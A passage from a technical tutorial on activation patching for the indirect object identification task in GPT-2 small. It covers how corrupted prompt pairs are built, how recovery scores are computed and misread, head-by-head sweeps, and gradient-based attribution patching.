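- The row for replacing names without changing the structure has three examples, and they don't all change the answer. "John and Alice ... John" calls for "Alice" and "Alice and Bob ... Alice" calls for "Bob", but "Alice and Mary ... Alice" still calls for "Mary".
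- The row for breaking the behaviour gives "John and Mary ... Alice" and "Alice and Mary ... John". Neither repeats a name, as intended. The first leaves both clean names available in the first clause, and the second leaves only "Mary" there.
- The row for changing all the names, which is the ABC prompt, gives its use as finding and confirming all relevant components. That is too broad if "relevant" includes parts that read the grammar or predict that a name comes next, because these can behave the same way in both prompts.

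A student can avoid this kind of mistake by writing out each corrupted prompt and answering the three questions from the swap table: which name is repeated, where it first occurs, and what the right answer is.

### Building the pairs

The two prompts in a pair must differ only in the intended way, and each token must be at the same position as its counterpart. Five rules prevent most mistakes.

1. Use names that are a single token when they follow a space. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, checked each name by inserting it into the phrase "I am {name}" for every model they tested.
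2. Build both prompts from the same template, with the same place and object. This guarantees equal length once the names match. Places and objects can then be longer than one token, since they are identical in both prompts. Wang and colleagues kept them to one token as well, because they averaged activations over different sentences.
3. Make new names different from the clean ones. If a script picks the third name at random from a list of 100 that includes "John" and "Mary", it will pick one of those two 2% of the time. The result would be either the clean prompt again or an S2 swap.
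4. Include both name orders in the clean set. The S2 swap and the order swap turn a BABA sentence into an ABBA sentence. If all the clean prompts are BABA, then all these corrupted prompts are ABBA, and the two sets differ in a systematic way. Only the name exchange keeps the original pattern.
5. Fix the pairing before comparing methods. Mueller and colleagues store a fixed set of corrupted prompts with each clean one, so that two methods can't differ just because they drew different names.

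In Nanda's set of eight prompts, swapping S2 in a sentence gives the other sentence in its pair. The corrupted batch therefore contains the same eight sentences as the clean batch, in a different order. Any preference for one name affects both batches equally.

When averaging over several templates, the same position can hold different kinds of token. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John", S2 is at position 10, counting the start-of-text marker as position 0. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John", S2 is at position 11, and position 10 is the full stop. Each pair of clean and corrupted prompts is still correctly aligned, but an average over position 10 would mix a name with a punctuation mark. The code should look up S1, IO, S2 and END in each sentence and average by role.

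A quick way to catch most mistakes is to print the positions where the two token lists differ. For the "John and Mary" sentence, these should be 10 for the S2 swap, 2 and 4 for the order swap, and 2, 4 and 10 for the name exchange. Any other position means the template, the object or the length has changed by accident.

### The prompts in recent studies

Recent studies don't share a standard corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues provide eight alternatives for each IOI sentence. One is called "ABC", a label Wang and colleagues had already used for sentences with three new names, but Mueller and colleagues' version changes only S2 to a third name, as in "Nick and John ... Bob". Results from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so it helps to check an example sentence before comparing numbers.

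One of the eight alternatives has no right answer. The other seven are the three swaps, random names in the original pattern, and random names combined with each swap. Mueller and colleagues found that the models did the task as well on all seven as on the original prompts.

The benchmark has two parts, and each uses a corrupted prompt chosen for its purpose. One part compares methods for finding the whole circuit, and its corrupted prompt has the third name at S2. The metric is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and corrupted prompts, but this corrupted prompt has no right answer, so anyone reproducing the results should check which two names' logits the code subtracts. Mueller and colleagues note in a footnote that replacing a name with a random one changes the task into choosing the indirect object over a random name.

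The other part tests whether a method can locate the subject's position and name separately inside the published heads. It uses all three swaps, which is sensible because the S2 swap alone always changes both. The best method's predictions of the model's logits had a mean squared error of 1.93 for position and 2.19 for the name. Swapping whole activations, without separating the two, gave 2.26 and 2.67. The improvement is modest, so the two signals may be harder to separate within the heads' outputs than the simple formula suggests.

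Huang and Hahn (2025) use two of the swaps in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, the order swap ("Position Swap") and the name exchange ("Name Swap"). They divide the residual stream into separate groups of directions, or subspaces, and patch one subspace at a time from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether each kind of information is in its own subspace.

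They use the order swap to follow the position signal through the model in three places:

- after layer 4, at the tokens that follow the two names in the first clause, where the previous token heads have recorded which name came before;
- after layer 6, at S2, where the duplicate token and induction heads have recorded where the repeated name first occurred;
- after layer 8, at END, where the S-inhibition heads have delivered that position.

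A fourth test traces the repeated name using the name exchange at END after layer 8. Huang and Hahn chose each place because earlier heads have finished writing the information there and later heads haven't yet read it. Even a well-chosen prompt can give a weak result at the wrong layer. If they patched after layer 3 instead, L4H11 could write the original record back, and if they patched after layer 5, the induction heads in that layer would already have read it.

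They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when a single subspace has nearly all of it. They regard a value above 0.6 as good. The three position tests scored 0.89, 0.71 and 0.63, while the name test scored 0.50. The position signal seems more concentrated than the name signal, although the gap at END is small and reverses under one of their other ways of scaling the effects. The S2 swap could not support this comparison because it changes position and name together.

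### Exploring with narrow prompts, confirming with wide ones

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, used to look for components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, used to test a proposed circuit as a whole. They recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and wide ones for confirming.

A narrow change makes a positive result easier to interpret. If a head responds to the order swap, it must depend in some way on the order of the names, since nothing else changed. If it responds to the ABC prompt, it could depend on the names, the repetition or the position. Narrow changes also help in denoising, where a single patch often restores too little to notice. One patch is more likely to restore the original behavior if the corrupted prompt disrupts fewer things. In noising, the usual problem is that too many components seem to matter, and a narrow change reduces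 their number.

A prompt is narrow when it changes few properties. The S2 swap edits one token but changes three of the facts the model uses, while the order swap edits two tokens and changes only one fact. The S2 swap is still a good first choice for the exercise because it's easy to build, it reverses the answer, and any effect has to appear at S2 or later. After using it to find a set of heads, a student can patch just those heads again with the name exchange and the order swap to see which signal each one carries. The prompt with a third name at S2 can then test for heads that respond to the repetition itself.

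Narrow prompts are too weak a test for confirming a circuit. The usual test replaces every activation outside the proposed circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt and checks that the model still answers "Mary". Suppose the proposed circuit carries the position signal but leaves out the heads that carry the repeated name. If the replacements come from order swaps, the repeated name is "John" in both prompts, so the omitted heads still supply it and the circuit passes despite being incomplete. Replacements from ABC prompts would supply an unrelated name and reveal the omission.

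Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise varying everything that the proposed circuit is supposed to track. ABC prompts do this well for a circuit that is only meant to explain the choice between two names. But ABC prompts in the same template can't test a claim about how the model recognises that someone is giving something to someone else, because every sentence describes giving. Testing that claim requires corrupted prompts with a different kind of sentence.

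## Turning logit differences into a recovery score

A patched logit difference of −1 is an improvement if the corrupted run gave −3 and a loss if it gave 0. The recovery score removes this ambiguity by placing the patched run on a scale between the two unpatched runs:

recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the average logit difference over all the prompts, always using the clean prompt's names. For the eight sentences in the TransformerLens notebook, the S2 swap gives a clean value of 3.55 and a corrupted value of −3.55. The magnitudes match exactly because the swap produces the same eight sentences with the answers exchanged. The denominator is 7.10, so each logit that a patch adds to the average difference raises the recovery score by about 0.14.

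| Patched logit difference | Recovery score | Odds of the clean answer against the other name |
|---|---|---|
| −4.26 | −0.10 | 1 to 71 |
| −3.55 (corrupted run) | 0 | 1 to 35 |
| −2.55 | 0.14 | 1 to 13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | even |
| 3.55 (clean run) | 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 4.26 | 1.10 | 71 to 1 |

Zhang and Nanda note that the score typically lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. Patching the negative name mover L10H7 gives a negative score. In the corrupted run, this head lowers the logit for "John", which helps "Mary". Its clean output lowers the logit for "Mary" instead, so patching that output in moves the model further from the clean answer. A score above 1 means that the logit difference in favour of the clean answer is larger in the patched run than in the clean run. This could happen if a patch restored the name movers while the negative name movers kept lowering the logit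 for "John".

Within a single heatmap, the scaling changes very little. It subtracts the same number from every head's logit difference and divides the result by the same positive number, so the heads keep their ranking. The same heads also pass Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations, because the mean and standard deviation change with the scores. The scaling matters when someone compares two heatmaps, when the denominator is close to zero, or when the code uses a different denominator for each prompt.

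### Why 0.5 can mean damage

On the S2-swap scale, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit difference of 0. A patch can score 0.5 by supplying half of what the corrupted run lacks. It can also score 0.5 by destroying all the information about the names, as the patch that makes every token equally likely does.

Milder damage raises the score too. Weakening the preference for the wrong name by a fraction f gives a score of f/2. A 20% reduction, for example, moves the logit difference from −3.55 to −2.84 and gives a score of 0.10. The notebook's scatter plots of single heads run only from −0.5 to 0.5, so damage alone could produce any positive score on them. A loss of information can't explain a score above 0.5, where the patched model favours the clean answer. Below 0.5, telling restoration from damage requires the log probabilities of the two names.

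### The same patch under an ABC prompt

*How to think about activation patching* points out that either prompt in the S2 swap could serve as the clean one. This makes the baselines symmetrical. A corrupted prompt with no repeated name has a different baseline.

An ABC prompt such as "Alice and Bob ... Carol" contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so its logit difference should be near 0. If each sentence appears in the dataset with both answers, giving both versions the same ABC prompt makes the average exactly 0. The logit difference is then "Mary" minus "John" for one version and "John" minus "Mary" for the other, computed from identical logits, so the two cancel. The same method works with a third name at S2. For a single sentence, the model's preference for "John" may put the baseline closer to −1 than to 0, so printing the value is safer than assuming it.

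With a baseline of 0, the denominator is 3.55, half its size under the S2 swap:

| Effect of the patch | Score under the S2 swap | Score under an ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to the logit difference | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Destroys all information about the names | 0.50 | 0 |
| Restores the clean logit difference | 1 | 1 |

Heatmaps from the two corruptions therefore can't be compared by colour. A head that scores 0.20 under the S2 swap has added 1.42 logits, while one that scores 0.30 under an ABC prompt has added only 1.07. The notebook's plotting function also centres the colours on zero without setting upper or lower limits, so the darkest shade stands for the largest value in each plot. Setting the same limits for every plot would make each shade stand for the same score, but that score would still represent a different number of logits under each corruption.

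The comparison is still unfair after converting the scores back to logits. Suppose a name mover's direct effect adds c to the logit difference in the clean run. In the S2-swap run, it copies the other name and adds −c, so patching in its clean output changes the logit difference by 2c, for a score of 2c/7.10. In an ABC run, it copies an unrelated name and adds about 0, so the patch changes the logit difference by c, for a score of c/3.55. The two scores are equal, although the first patch moved the logit difference twice as far. This holds only for direct effects on the output, not for effects through later layers.

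The safest practice is to report the raw values beside the score. arena-in-12-weeks' *Finding circuits in language models*, an unofficial companion to the ARENA exercise, has students record the clean, corrupted and patched values and the patch direction. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which compares methods for finding circuits, reports normalised scores but also lists GPT-2 small's unnormalised baseline on each task. An example of the corrupted prompt is just as useful. *APP* (2025), a paper on a faster form of path patching, generates its corrupted prompts with ARENA's dataset code and a command that replaces all three names, but its example sentence changes only S2, to "Alex". Both kinds of prompt should have an average baseline near 0, so a reader couldn't tell from the baseline alone which kind a study used.

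### When the order swap breaks the score

Swapping the name order to "Mary and John ... John" leaves "Mary" as the right answer, so the model should do about equally well on both prompts. If the clean set contains every sentence in both name orders, the swap only rearranges the batch, so the clean and corrupted averages are identical and the formula divides by zero.

If the clean set contains only one order, the denominator is just the small difference that the order makes, and the score isn't useful for judging a patch. For example, if the clean average is 3.55 and the order-swapped average is 3.45, the denominator is 0.1. A patch that lowers the logit difference by only 0.05 then scores −0.5, and one that raises it by 1 scores 10.

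Experiments with the order swap should therefore report raw logit differences. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from order-swapped sentences, the logit difference dropped by 4.54, which is easy to interpret. With the invented baseline of 3.45, the recovery formula would turn that drop into a score of −44.

Another option is to divide the drop by the clean value alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of patching single directions inside activations, uses such a measure on IOI and calls it the fractional logit difference decrease. A value of 0% means no change, 100% means the model no longer prefers either name, and anything higher means it prefers the subject. The drop of 4.54 is 128% on this measure. The measure stays stable under the order swap because the corrupted run isn't in the denominator, but it still fails if the clean logit difference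 is close to zero.

### Scores for noising

In noising, the patched run starts from the clean prompt, so a patch with no effect has a recovery score of 1. Most heads have little effect, and a heatmap of recovery scores would be strongly coloured almost everywhere. Subtracting 1 from every score fixes this:

noising score = (patched − clean) / (clean − corrupted)

No effect now scores 0, and a patch that brings the logit difference all the way down to the corrupted value scores −1. Some researchers drop the minus sign so that more damage gives a higher number. The table compares the common measures for a patch that lowers the logit difference by 2, from 3.55 to 1.55:

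| Measure | Formula | S2 swap | ABC prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery score | (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Noising score | (patched − clean) / (clean − corrupted) | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| Fractional decrease | (clean − patched) / clean | 56% | 56% |
| Ratio to the clean run | patched / clean | 44% | 44% |

A noising score of −1 also means different things under the two corruptions. With an ABC prompt, it means the model no longer prefers "Mary" to "John". With the S2 swap, it means the model prefers "John" by 35 to 1, and a model with no preference between the two names would score −0.5.

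The ratio in the last row is common in tests of whole circuits. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) divides the IOI circuit's logit difference, 3.119, by the full model's, 3.484, and gets 0.895. A higher ratio isn't always better, because a ratio far above 1 means the circuit no longer behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. This happened on sentences that mention the indirect object twice, where the full model's logit difference fell to 2.138 while the circuit's stayed high.

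### Averaging before dividing

The recovery score should be a ratio of averages: average each run's logit difference over the prompts, then divide once. Computing a ratio for every prompt and averaging those gives a different number, and a single prompt with a small denominator can dominate it. In this invented example, a patch adds 0.70 to the logit difference on both prompts:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Denominator | Change | Change / denominator |
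|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 3.40 | −3.60 | 7.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Prompt the model can barely do | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.50 |
| Average | 1.75 | −1.85 | 3.60 | 0.70 | |

The ratio of averages is 0.70/3.60, or 0.19. The average of the ratios is 1.80, which suggests that the patch did far more than restore the clean behaviour. If the values in the second row were −0.10 and 0.10, that prompt would score −3.50 and the average of the ratios would be −1.70, although the patch still added 0.70 both times. Prompts like this can occur with difficult pairs of names, such as Lisa and Katie.

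The mistake makes little difference on Nanda's eight prompts under the S2 swap, because the two sentences in each pair share a denominator and the four denominators range only from 6.5 to 8.4. A patch that added one logit to every sentence would score 0.141 with the correct method and 0.142 with the mistaken one. If the baseline were 0 on every prompt, the denominators would be the clean values, which range from 1.72 to 5.77, and the scores would be 0.28 and 0.32.

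*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found the same problem in tests of the published IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before taking a percentage, which gave lower scores than averaging each prompt's percentage. Some of the individual percentages were in the tens of thousands. The ratio of averages avoids such extremes but hides how much the prompts vary. The circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. Plotting the raw change on each prompt shows this variation without any division.

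Some studies need a score for each prompt. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies the task to a language model with a different architecture, includes two safeguards in its code. One replaces a prompt's denominator with 1 if it is exactly 0. This prevents an error, but the prompt's score is then a change in logits instead of a fraction, and the code still divides by near-zero values such as 0.001.

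The other safeguard takes the absolute value of the denominator, for prompts where the model gives the wrong name a higher logit. Suppose the clean value is −0.5 and the corrupted value is 0.5, so the ordinary denominator is −1. A patch that raises the logit difference to 1.0 moves the model towards the right answer, but it scores −0.5 with the ordinary denominator and 0.5 with the absolute value. However, a score of 1 no longer corresponds to clean behaviour on these prompts, because the unpatched clean run scores −1.

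### Checking the scoring code

Most errors in the scoring code show up when a student passes the unpatched logits through it. The corrupted run should score 0 and the clean run should score 1. The table gives the results for some common mistakes with the S2-swap baselines:

| Mistake | Corrupted run scores | Clean run scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Numerator written as corrupted minus patched | 0 | −1 |
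| Clean and corrupted baselines exchanged | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt's answers used for the patched run only | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt's answers used for the corrupted baseline only | division by zero | division by zero |
| Corrupted prompt's answers used for all three runs | 0 | 1 |

A reversed numerator is the easiest of these mistakes to miss because the right heads still stand out in the heatmap. But their colours are reversed, so the name movers look harmful and the negative name movers look helpful.

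Scoring only the corrupted baseline with its own answers makes both baselines 3.55, so the recovery formula divides by zero. On the "John and Mary" sentence alone, the baselines would differ slightly, so the code would run without an error, but a patch that changed nothing would score below −40.

Using the corrupted prompt's answers for all three runs passes the test because the sign changes cancel, so the recovery scores are correct. But the raw logit differences have the wrong signs (the clean run's is −3.55) and would mislead anyone who read them separately.

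The same test shows which convention an unfamiliar notebook uses, including the ARENA exercise set. If the function returns −1 for the corrupted run and 0 for the clean run, it uses the noising convention.

The test is worth repeating whenever the corrupted prompt changes, because the notebook's scoring function reads its two baselines from global variables and keeps using the old values until someone recomputes them. If a student switches from the S2 swap to ABC prompts and reruns only the patching loop, an unpatched corrupted run with a logit difference of 0 scores 0.5, and every head whose patch has no effect appears to restore half of the behaviour.

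## The sweep from residual stream to layers, heads and positions

Once the scoring code is in place, the remaining step is to loop over activations, patching them one at a time into the corrupted run and recording each recovery score. The loop usually starts with large activations and moves to smaller ones. The residual stream at one position contains everything the model has stored there so far, so patching it gives large scores, which narrow down which heads to examine. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, a study of another task in a smaller model, uses the same order, with the residual stream first and then every head.

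The table lists the stages of a sweep that uses denoising and the S2 swap on the eight 15-token prompts in the TransformerLens notebook. Each run processes all eight prompts at once.

| Stage | Activation | Runs | Scores known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The stream at the start of one layer, at one position | 180 | 125 |
| Attention layers | The summed output of a layer's 12 heads, at one position | 180 | 124 |
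| MLPs | One MLP's output, at one position | 180 | 124 |
| Heads | One head's output, at all positions | 144 | 0 |
| Value vectors | One head's value vectors, at all positions | 144 | 0 |
| Attention patterns | One head's attention weights, at all positions | 144 | 0 |
| Heads by position | One head's output, at one position | 2,160 | 1,488 |

The last column counts the scores that a student can work out without running anything. These scores are still worth computing once, because a wrong value indicates a bug.

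### The residual stream, by layer and position

The code patches the residual stream at the start of each of the 12 layers and at each of the 15 positions. The result is a heatmap with a row for each layer and a column for each position.

Of the 180 cells, the 120 at positions 0 to 9 score 0, apart from rounding errors, because the prompts first differ at S2 and causal masking keeps activations at earlier positions identical in both runs.

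The top row is also predictable. At the start of layer 0, the stream holds just the embeddings, which differ between the prompts only at S2. Patching S2 there turns the corrupted prompt into the clean prompt, so the score is exactly 1. Patching any of the four later positions changes nothing, so the score is 0.

Only the other 55 cells are informative, and nearly all of the effect in them is in two columns, S2 and END. In the early layers, patching S2 restores almost all of the clean behaviour and patching END does almost nothing. This reverses around layers 7 and 8. Patching the words between S2 and END has very little effect in any layer.

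The prompts differ only at S2 and the model gives its answer at END, so the information had to start at S2 and finish at END. The heatmap shows that it moves between them without passing through "gave", "the" or "bag", and that most of the move happens within two layers.

Each row shows the residual stream before the named layer runs, so a bright END cell in row 9 reflects what layers 0 to 8 wrote at that position. It is easy to misread the cell as the effect of layer 9, and so to attribute the effect of the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

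In the S2 column, patching has little effect after layer 8 because the S-inhibition heads have already read the corrupted information at S2 and passed it on to END. The vector from the clean run still contains the clean information at S2 in those later layers.

A bright cell means that the information distinguishing the two prompts passes through that place, not that the model computes anything there. For example, the S2 cell in the top row scores 1 before any layer has run.

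The heatmap also can't show how much the information has been processed by the time it moves. In the published circuit, the model detects the repetition at S2 and sends the result to END. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes another mechanism, in which the heads in layers 7 and 8 copy just the name "John" from S2 to END and later layers remove it from the candidates. This would fit the heatmap equally well, because both mechanisms move the important information from S2 to END in the same two layers.

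The logit lens applies the model's final step to an unfinished residual stream, skipping the remaining layers. This helps to separate information about the answer from the answer itself. In the TransformerLens notebook, the logit lens shows that almost all of the logit difference appears at attention layer 9, yet patching END at the start of layer 9 restores most of the clean behaviour. At that point, END already contains the signal that steers the name movers, although it doesn't yet favour "Mary" much.

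### Attention layers and MLPs

The residual stream accumulates each layer's output, so once information reaches a position, patching the stream there can have a large effect at many later layers. Patching the output of one attention layer or one MLP tests only what that layer adds. This takes 180 runs for the attention layers and 180 for the MLPs.

Positions 0 to 9 again score 0 for the same reason. In layer 11, positions 10 to 13 also score 0, because no later attention layer can carry their contents to END.

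In the TransformerLens results, early attention layers matter at S2 and later ones matter at END. Layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, have a clear effect at END that direct logit attribution misses. Layer 9 has a positive effect, while layers 10 and 11 don't.

A layer's score is the net effect of its 12 heads, so it can hide heads with opposing effects. Layer 10, for example, contains the name mover L10H0 and the negative name mover L10H7. Anyone who skipped every layer with a low or negative score would miss both.

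Most MLPs score close to zero, which makes sense for a task that mainly requires moving names between positions. They may still be necessary, since patching doesn't detect computation that is the same on both prompts.

The exception is MLP 0, which has a large effect at S2. The notebook suggests that MLP 0 is finishing the token embedding rather than detecting the repeated name. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end, although these are different tasks. MLP 0 may compensate for this, so that later layers that use the token's identity mostly read it from MLP 0's output.

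If so, copying MLP 0's clean output to S2 has nearly the same effect as changing "Mary" back to "John" in the prompt. The patch would score highly for almost any task in which the two prompts differ by one word. The notebook calls its evidence for this only suggestive. MLP 0 also reads the output of the layer 0 heads, including the duplicate token head L0H1, so its clean output could also contain some of the signal about the repeated name, and the patch can't separate that signal from the effect of changing the word.

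One check is to patch MLP 0 on an unrelated pair of sentences that differ in one word. If MLP 0 scores highly at the changed word there too, its score on the IOI task is poor evidence that it belongs to the IOI circuit.

### Ten heads in three groups

The next stage patches one head at a time, at all positions together. The notebook patches z, the head's weighted average of value vectors, which has 64 numbers at each position in GPT-2 small. The head multiplies z by a fixed matrix to get its output, so patching z is equivalent to patching the output.

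The TransformerLens notebook picks out ten heads from the 144:

| Group | Heads | Where the output matters | Role in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | S2 | Duplicate token head (L3H0) and induction heads |
| Middle | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | END | S-inhibition heads |
| Late | L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | END | Name mover (L9H9) and negative name movers |

The groups of heads fit the residual stream heatmap well. The early heads write at S2 while the important information is still there, the middle heads are in the two layers where it moves to END, and the late heads act on it there. All four S-inhibition heads in the published circuit are on the list.

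The S2 swap can't show what the previous token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, do at position 3, so their absence is expected. Any small score for either head must come from its output at position 10 or later, such as at "gave", where the head can attend back to S2.

L9H6's absence is more surprising, because it is one of the two heads with the largest positive direct contributions to the logit difference. Patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. If later heads offset most of what L9H6 adds, its patching score can be modest even though it copies the right name. A student who finds L9H6 with direct logit attribution but not with patching hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

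### Patching values and patterns separately

A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it reads there. At END, for example:

z = sum over positions of (attention weight × value vector)

Patching the value vectors keeps the corrupted run's attention weights but supplies clean values. Patching the attention pattern does the opposite. Each sweep takes 144 runs. The TransformerLens notebook copies a head's whole pattern at once, so the weights at each position still sum to one.

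The value heatmap is hard to interpret by itself. A scatter plot with a point for each head, with value score on the horizontal axis and output score on the vertical axis, is much clearer. The middle heads have high scores on both axes. The early and late heads have large output scores but value scores near zero, so something other than their values must explain their effect. Patching the patterns has large effects for the early and late heads and little effect for the middle ones.

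The reason is clear from where the heads attend in "John and Mary ... John" and "John and Mary ... Mary":

| Head | Writes at | Attends to in the clean run | Attends to in the corrupted run | Does the value there differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | S2 | 2, the first "John" | 4, the first "Mary" | No |
| L5H5 | S2 | 3, the word after "John" | 5, the word after "Mary" | No |
| L8H6 | END | 10, "John" | 10, "Mary" | Yes |
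| L9H9 | END | 4, "Mary" | 2, "John" | No |

L9H9 attends to a different name in each run. The value vectors at both names are the same in the two runs, because both positions come before S2. Patching in the clean values therefore leaves the head copying "John", while patching in the clean attention pattern makes it copy "Mary". The same reasoning applies to L3H0 and L5H5, which also attend to positions in the first clause.

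L8H6 attends from END to S2 in both runs, so its attention pattern hardly changes. The value at S2 changes because S2 contains information about a different repeated name in the corrupted run. Patching in the clean value therefore has a large effect.

This sharp division is partly a result of the S2 swap. The swap leaves the first clause unchanged, so patching the values of a head that attends only to that clause has no effect. If the corrupted prompt changed the names in the first clause, the name movers' values would differ too.

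The notebook also reports that a head's value score and pattern score add up to roughly its output score. If A and v are the weights and values from the corrupted run, and ΔA and Δv are the changes needed to get the clean ones, then:

clean z − corrupted z = (ΔA × v) + (A × Δv) + (ΔA × Δv)

The pattern patch supplies the ΔA × v term and the value patch supplies A × Δv. Neither includes the ΔA × Δv term, which is nonzero only where both change at the same position. With the S2 swap, Δv is zero at positions 0 to 9, and for the middle heads ΔA is small, so the missing term is small in both cases. The scores can still differ from an exact sum because later layers are nonlinear.

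The attention patterns on the clean prompts match the roles in the published circuit. Nanda was puzzled at first that L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the word after the repeated name's first mention rather than the name itself. To check whether they were induction heads, he ran the model on a random sequence of 100 tokens repeated once, and they again attended to the token after the current token's earlier copy.

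### One head at one position

Patching each head at each position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs. Of these, 1,440 are at positions before S2 and must score 0. Another 48 are for layer 11 heads at positions 10 to 13, which can't affect END. That leaves 672 runs that could have a nonzero score.

Most students don't need all 672 runs. Patching only the ten heads from the earlier sweep at positions 10 to 14 takes 50. This smaller sweep would miss a head whose effects at two positions cancel out, which is the main reason to run the full set. TransformerLens has ready-made functions for sweeps like these in its *transformer_lens.patching* module.

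Nanda got much the same results from patching heads by position as from patching whole heads, because each head acts mainly at one position. The early heads act at S2, and the middle and late heads at END. This heatmap shows the position where a head writes its output, so L8H6 is bright at END even though the information it writes comes from S2. If value vectors were patched by position instead, L8H6 would be bright at S2, because a value vector belongs to the position the head reads from.

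These scores don't show which heads pass information to which others. The usual next step for finding those connections is path patching.

### Estimating the patches with gradients

GPT-2 small is small enough for a full sweep, but the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients:

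estimated change = sum of (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the logit difference in the corrupted run would change if each number in the activation increased slightly. The formula relies on this rate staying constant as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean value. Dividing the estimate by 7.10, the gap between the clean and corrupted average logit differences, puts it on the same scale as the recovery scores.

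The method has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompts and store the activations.
3. Run backwards from the corrupted logit difference and store the gradient for each activation.
4. Multiply and add to get the estimate for any patch.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes instead of 2,160. Nanda estimates that on GPT-2 XL, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt this way would be about 30,000 times faster. Students who add this to the exploratory notebook have to turn gradients back on, because the notebook disables them to save memory.

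A head's estimate over all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position, and an attention layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates. Estimates for heads in different layers don't add up this way, because the later head's input depends on the earlier head's output.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the method worked well for head outputs, value vectors and attention patterns. It worked badly for the residual stream and MLP 0, where patching makes a large change.

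LayerNorm causes much of the error in estimates for the residual stream. It rescales the stream to a fixed size, so making the vector slightly longer doesn't change LayerNorm's output. The gradient-based estimate therefore leaves out any part of a patch that lies along the stream's current direction. That part is usually small for a single head, but it can be large when a patch replaces the whole stream, and the estimate can then be far off. Nanda expected the method to work almost perfectly near the last layer, where little computation remains, but LayerNorm made it inaccurate there too.

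Attention weights cause a different problem because they flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose a name mover divides its attention between two names, and a patch to an earlier head moves its weight on "Mary" from 0.3 to 0.7. Extrapolating from the slope at 0.3 gives an increase of 0.36, close to the true 0.40. If the patch instead moves the weight from 0.05 to 0.95, the slope at 0.05 is much flatter and gives an increase of only 0.28, but the true increase is 0.90. The estimate would make the earlier head look less than a third as important as it is. The published name movers put 0.59 of their attention on IO on average, so many of the shifts on this task are probably moderate.

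Attribution patching can do much worse in other models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts and found a correlation of only 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. When they changed the backward pass to treat attention weights, the LayerNorm scale and part of each activation function as constants, the correlation rose to 0.956. Accuracy can also vary widely between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.946 and 0.089 for two models that turn images and instructions into actions.

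Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to tell which estimates to trust. Most of the error, they find, comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They approximate it with the next term of the Taylor series:

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, and H is the matrix describing how the gradient changes with the activation. The reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the original estimate. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the estimate may even have the wrong sign.

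For the IOI exercise, attribution patching is safest when used to choose candidates for real patching. Including a few unimportant heads adds only a few runs, but a head whose effect is wrongly estimated to be near zero may never be patched. It therefore makes sense to choose a generous number of candidates, including those with large negative estimates.

### Errors in reading the heatmaps

The TransformerLens notebook averages over eight prompts but labels the columns with the words of the first. The position 4 column is labeled "Mary", the right answer in that prompt, but position 4 holds the indirect object in only four of the prompts and the subject in the other four. The mixing doesn't matter with the S2 swap, because that column scores zero. With a corrupted prompt that edits the first clause, the column would combine the effects of IO and S1, and a student might attribute all of them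 to the indirect object. The notebook's attention plots have a related limitation, since they show only the first prompt.

The negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 have large negative scores, but on a colour scale from 0 to 1 they look the same as heads with no effect. The notebook instead centres its scale on zero, with positive scores in blue and negative ones in red, although readers used to temperature maps may take red to mean a strong positive effect. A list of the top heads by score would also leave out the negative name movers, so the notebook sorts by absolute value when it chooses the ten heads whose attention it plots.

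One large value can also hide small ones. If MLP 0 scored 0.8 and another MLP scored 0.08, the second would span only a tenth of the colour range and could look blank. Plotting the other 11 MLPs without MLP 0 solves this.

**The scores aren't shares of a total.** L9H9 contributes 2.99 directly to the average logit difference of 3.55, which looks like 84% of the behaviour. The TransformerLens notebook tests this by setting the head's output at END to zero. If the contributions were independent, the logit difference would fall to about 0.57. It falls only to 2.92, a drop of 18%. (The notebook's text gives the result as 2.99, apparently confusing it with the head's direct contribution.)

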